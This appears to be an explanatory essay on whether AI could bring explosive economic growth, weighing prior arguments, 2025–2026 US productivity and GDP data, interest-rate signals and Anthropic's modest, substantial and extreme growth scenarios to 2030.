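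Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that had risen exponentially. METR's time horizon, which grew more than 200-fold between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, is now a good candidate. Its growth weakens the claim that exponential inputs bring only linear gains, but doesn't show that performance would keep rising exponentially without larger inputs, because spending on AI also grew enormously over those years.

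His case also doesn't apply directly to explosive economic growth. In a footnote, he distinguishes the claim he is arguing against from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Binder's fully automated economy can double in about a year with present technology and machines no more capable than the workers they replace. A low prior for superintelligence therefore doesn't necessarily imply a low prior for that economy, which depends on cheap, capable robots and very high investment rather than on superintelligence.

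### Where to start from

Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but he doesn't think it is that extraordinary to claim that AI will transform the world within decades. He compares scepticism about this claim with scepticism about a founder who says her company will be the next Google. Almost no start-up becomes another Google, so she has to explain what makes hers different. This is reasoning from a reference class, and the answer depends on which past cases the class includes.

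One version of the argument notes that people have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that this century isn't a random choice, because the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and computers are less than a century old. After allowing for some of this, he gets a starting probability of about 1 in 1,000. That is still roughly a hundred times lower than his own estimate, so he accepts that there is a burden of proof.

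He also describes an Open Philanthropy report that starts from the history of AI research instead. If researchers began trying to build human-level AI in 1956 and had failed for 65 years by 2021, Laplace's rule would give about a 19% chance of success by 2036. The report adjusts the method and estimates an 8% chance by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. These are estimates for human-level AI, so the chance of explosive growth would be lower unless such AI always led to it.

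In *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky says such calculations are mainly meant to rebut the idea that there is a giant burden of proof. They do this fairly well. More confident forecasts also need stronger evidence. Fisher and Severini find that the heaviest burden falls on people who call a transformation inevitable, and someone who gives it a 20% chance needs to prove much less.

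### Vinding's two models of intelligence and growth

Vinding thinks people often disagree about takeoff because they use "intelligence" in two senses. It can mean an individual's cognitive abilities or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes the second kind, which includes rockets, factories and fuel as well as clever engineers.

In one of Vinding's two models, individual cognitive ability is by far the main thing that drives and limits progress. Once machines surpass people at enough mental tasks, the economy could double within months or weeks. In his other model, people are one part of a large network of interdependent tools and industries. Energy, manufacturing and scientific instruments also limit growth, so progress stays close to existing trends even if AI surpasses every human cognitive ability. Vinding places Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom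 near the first model, and himself and Naam near the second. Hanson fits neither well, because he expects explosive growth from a whole economy of AI systems.

Vinding points out that human brains haven't grown larger in the past 20,000 years, and that some people back then may have had brains 15% to 20% larger than today's average. Growth still rose enormously, so better tools and culture must explain most of the change. But the number of brains has risen about 1,900-fold since 10,000 BCE, which speeds up growth in Kremer's model, and a factor that never improves can still be a weak link. So unchanged brains are compatible with both models.

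The models give different estimates of how much output would rise if thinking became free and everything else stayed the same. If the elasticity is 0.5 and displaced workers stay idle, the weak-links formula gives a rise of only a quarter when thinking makes up 20% of costs, but a tenfold rise when it makes up 90%. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of a 50% rise is much closer to what Vinding expects.

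Vinding's case is weaker if AI can also control robots. People build the mines, power stations and factories that he lists as separate limits, so robots that could do the same work would loosen many of those limits at once. Vinding also points to technologies that are already close to physical limits, such as electric motors that are around 90% efficient. One reader replied that crushing rock, a basic step in mining, is only about 1% efficient. Vinding's comparison of past brains with past tools can't show whether machines can expand these industries cheaply, which is an engineering question.

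### How evidence changes the starting estimate

Suppose two people start with the estimates of 3% and 47% for an acceleration during the next century. Engineers then test whether robots can cheaply do a job that seemed likely to hold back growth, such as rewiring an old house. If success is nine times as likely in a world where growth will accelerate as in one where it won't, a successful test raises the two estimates to 21% and 89%. A second, independent success of the same strength raises them to 71% and 99%. Two failures that were equally strong evidence against an acceleration would instead lower the original estimates to 0.04% and 1%. Two such results in the same direction would matter more than whether we count history in centuries or doublings.

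Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help estimate some of the most important numbers. In the basic model of AI research, progress slows if the returns to research are 0.8 and accelerates if they are 1.2. Both versions use the same equation with the same number of parameters, so neither is simpler, and researchers have to measure the returns.

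## Whether present data and forecasts show an acceleration

By official figures, the American economy was growing well in late 2026, but not unusually fast. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put GDP growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). That is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year; in the quarter itself, it rose by 1.1%. Growth had been 2.5% in the first quarter and 2.2% in the second, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*. One strong quarter shows little about whether growth is accelerating. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) also gives 4.3% for the third quarter of 2025, and growth soon slowed again.

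Output per hour worked is a more direct sign of whether AI is making the economy more productive. The table shows its growth in American businesses outside farming, using figures from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish news report.

| Period | Growth of output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
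| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to late 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The last figure came out before the November revision to GDP, which would raise that figure by roughly 0.3 percentage points. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but more slowly than in the decade after 1995, when it grew about 3% a year. But the fastest recent growth was in 2024, when businesses used AI much less than they do now.

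AI's contribution so far is probably too small to see in these statistics. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of work and that people used it for about a tenth of that. They assume it raised productivity on those tasks by 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, or 35% to 57%. Labour receives 60% of income in their model, so the total gain since 2024 is between

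0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 0.25% and 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.45 ≈ 0.4%

The November revision alone changed the level of GDP by about 0.2%.

### Spending on data centres

AI has affected GDP mainly through the money companies spend on it. When an American company buys a $100,000 server made in Mexico, investment rises by $100,000, but statisticians subtract the same amount as an import, so GDP stays the same. Construction work on the building that houses the server counts in full toward GDP.

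Carpinelli and colleagues, three economists at the Bank of Italy, estimated how much investment in computers, related equipment and software added to growth in 2025 after deducting imports. In the first quarter it added almost 0.3 percentage points, compared with more than one point before the deduction. It added 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, and accounted for about 20% of all growth over the nine months. Consumer spending added far more in the second and third quarters. The economist Jason Furman had attributed 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of the year to information processing equipment and software. His figure is compatible with the 20% estimate because much of that demand was for goods made abroad.

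Demand from American consumers and private investors also grew much faster than GDP in the second and third quarters of 2026, at annual rates of 4.6% and 5.8%, and imports rose. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, quoted in dpa-AFX's *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), expects growth to depend increasingly on a boom in capital spending.

A boom in data-centre investment adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. If this investment goes from 1% of GDP to 2% in a year, and all of it is domestic, it adds about one percentage point to growth. If it stays at 2% the next year, it adds almost nothing, and the lasting benefit has to come from what the data centres produce.

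Carpinelli and colleagues infer that sales of AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment itself. They estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and about $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so it would pay for itself in five to nine months. But they assume that cloud companies get their published prices, that the racks are always busy and that a large share of the services goes to final users. When another business buys the services, as the law firm did in the earlier example, GDP counts only what that business sells to final users.

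### What GDP can miss

Statisticians adjust output for prices, so an error in a price index causes an error in measured growth. If spending on software rises by 10% and the index shows steady prices, but prices for software of the same quality fall by 5%, real output rises by almost 16% rather than the measured 10%. The November revision, which raised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, came largely from new data on software prices.

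Quality is particularly hard to measure for AI, because each year's models can do things that earlier ones couldn't. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If spending triples in a year while the price of a given quality falls tenfold, quality-adjusted output rises 30-fold.

Even this would have a limited effect on GDP, because statisticians weight each product by its share of spending. Suppose AI services rise from 0.1% of GDP to 0.3%. With an average share of 0.2%, the contribution to growth is

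0.2% × ln 30 ≈ 0.7 percentage points

Without a quality adjustment, output triples and the contribution is 0.2% × ln 3, or about 0.2 percentage points. Official figures would therefore understate growth by nearly half a percentage point. This estimate is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because it assumes that final users buy all the services and that they value a tenfold fall in the price of reaching a given test score as much as a tenfold fall in the price of anything else.

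As a technology gets cheaper, its weight in GDP can also shrink, as computers' share of income did after the 1990s. Further improvements then add less to GDP. GDP leaves out most of what people do for themselves at home, so free help with a tax return or a child's homework hardly counts.

These errors could make 3% growth look like 2.5%, but they couldn't hide explosive growth, because statisticians would notice if the number of houses, cars and power stations doubled every few years.

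### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus tested whether several statistics were already changing as they should if a singularity were near. He defined a singularity as a point after which growth accelerates sharply because computing can replace other inputs. Most of his tests did not show the expected change, and the quantities that were moving in the right direction were changing so slowly that he concluded a singularity was not near.

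The table compares five of Nordhaus's signs with the recent American figures above and others from the same reports. The comparison is rough because it uses investment where he used the capital stock.

| Expected sign | Recent data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | 3.2% in 2024, 2.3% in 2025, 2.1% in the latest year | Fails |
| Capital's share of income rises | Labour's share fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947 | Passes |
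| Information technology makes up more of all capital | It accounted for all growth in private investment in early and mid-2025 | Probably passes |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Investment growth slowed from 7.1% to 1.0% during 2025 while GDP growth rose | Fails |
| Wages grow ever faster | Real hourly pay rose 1.0% in the latest year | Fails |

The two passed tests are weak evidence for an approaching explosion. Labour's share can also fall because companies have more power over prices, and companies can buy more computers without making the economy grow faster. The failed wage test is weak evidence against an explosion, because models disagree about how wages would change. Wages rise quickly in Nordhaus's model, but in a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh they fall by about 85% once automation passes a critical point. The productivity test is the most informative of the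 five, but it would detect an acceleration only after the acceleration had begun.

### What interest rates imply

Financial markets might give an earlier warning. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected explosive growth, long-term real interest rates would already be high. People who expect to be far richer have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them more. The standard formula is

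r = ρ + θ × g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at one, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Expecting human extinction would also raise rates, since savings would be worthless afterwards.

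The formula needs adjusting when investors are unsure about future growth. Suppose growth will be 2% a year for the next 20 years, then either 2% or 30% a year for the ten years after that. The table gives the real interest rate on a 30-year bond under the same assumptions, with continuously compounded rates.

| Probability of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
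| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The 30-year inflation-protected US government bond paid about 2.5% above inflation during 2025. That yield is hard to reconcile with most investors expecting explosive growth within a few decades, but it is little help in telling whether they give such growth a probability of zero or 10%. A 10% chance would hardly change the yield, because investors value the bond mostly for the case in which the growth doesn't come and they need the money.

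Critics also question the link between growth and saving. An office worker who expects AI to enrich the economy but take her job should save more, which lowers interest rates. Few people can borrow today against wealth they expect in 2045. Investors may also be wrong about AI, and anyone who bets against them could wait many years for a profit. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term bond yields tended to fall after major AI releases, the opposite of what one would expect if each release had made explosive growth seem more likely.

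### What the forecasts assume

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Twelve are no higher than 2.8 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

The low estimates are less independent than they seem. The IMF's estimate for Europe, 0.2 points a year, is based on the same three inputs as Acemoglu's 0.07 for the United States. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate of 0.15 uses his 23% figure for profitable automation. A euro-area estimate of about 0.3 also uses his method. If that method leaves out something important, all four estimates are too low.

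Higher estimates come from assuming that AI does more. Goldman Sachs got 1.5 points in 2023 by assuming that AI could replace up to a quarter of current work and that most businesses would adopt it. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek got 2.8 by assuming that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and permanently increases the pace of innovation. The 18% estimate comes from Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation within 20 years, and the 30% estimate from Epoch AI's GATE model. Both are conditional estimates of total growth. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, a co-author of GATE, as saying he doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

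### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues put low and high assumptions into one model of the American economy up to the start of 2030. Their paper, published in September 2026, attaches no probabilities to the results. The dollar figures, in 2025 prices, are from Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
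| Share of that work in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP in 2030 | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Jack Clark of Anthropic cited the $44 trillion figure in October, and news reports gave a growth rate of 15% a year and a doubling time of four and a half years. An economy growing 15% a year takes five years to double, but the paper uses continuous growth rates. A continuous rate of 15.4% equals annual growth of 16.6%, which doubles output in 4.5 years. The economy grows that fast only at the end of the period, and its growth from mid-2026 to 2030 averages about 10% a year.

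Even the extreme scenario therefore stays well below 30%. It covers only cognitive work and leaves out rapid progress in robotics. It also omits some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up, so AI-driven discoveries raise the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call this estimate a likely lower bound.

In another respect, the extreme scenario is very optimistic, because it requires 56% more capital in 2030 than an economy without AI would have. The model values capital at about 3.5 times yearly output, so the extra capital is worth roughly $66 trillion. Building it in three and a half years would take almost $19 trillion a year, about 60% of present American GDP. The substantial scenario requires about $4.6 trillion a year, while large technology companies were expected to invest $300 billion to $350 billion in 2025. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge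 that they allow more capital than five years of ordinary saving would provide, but reason that much of it would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can install in a year or two. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly as the model assumes, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher than without AI, instead of 32%.

All three scenarios start from the same conditions in mid-2026, and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027. Growth in 2026 therefore can't show which of them the economy is following.

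### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

Two people can make the same growth forecast for different reasons. Suppose one gives very capable AI a 10% chance and expects it to bring 12% growth, while another gives it a 50% chance and expects 4%. If both expect 2% growth without it, both forecast average growth of 3%.

In a 2026 survey, Ezra Karger and co-authors asked 69 economists, along with AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at prediction), what would happen to the economy in each of three scenarios for AI progress. This largely separates disagreement about AI's economic effects from disagreement about how quickly AI will improve, because everyone answering for a given scenario assumes the same progress. Even in the fastest scenario, the economists typically expected growth of only a few per cent a year, so doubts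 about whether AI will become capable can't explain their answer.

In the simplest form of Anthropic's model, the productivity gain is the product of labour's share of income, the share of work AI can affect, how widely people use AI and the gain on each task. The table combines the model's modest and extreme settings to show why the distinction matters.

| Share of work AI can affect | Use and gain per task | Rise in productivity by 2030 |
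|---|---|---|
| Modest | Modest | 0.7% |
| Extreme | Modest | 1.8% |
| Modest | Extreme | 5.8% |
| Extreme | Extreme | 14.4% |

Changing only the first setting from modest to extreme multiplies the gain by 2.5, while changing the other two multiplies it by eight. The settings aren't fully independent, since a more capable system also saves more time on each task and gives businesses more reason to use it.

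The same paper includes a survey of 10,980 American adults. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, which is close to the extreme scenario, but to be used for only 40% of the work it could do. About 30% thought it would save no time on a task suited to it. When Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, and the middle half of results ranged from about 3% to 10%. The survey didn't ask respondents for their own growth forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked a broader question, about 80% of each group surveyed expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).
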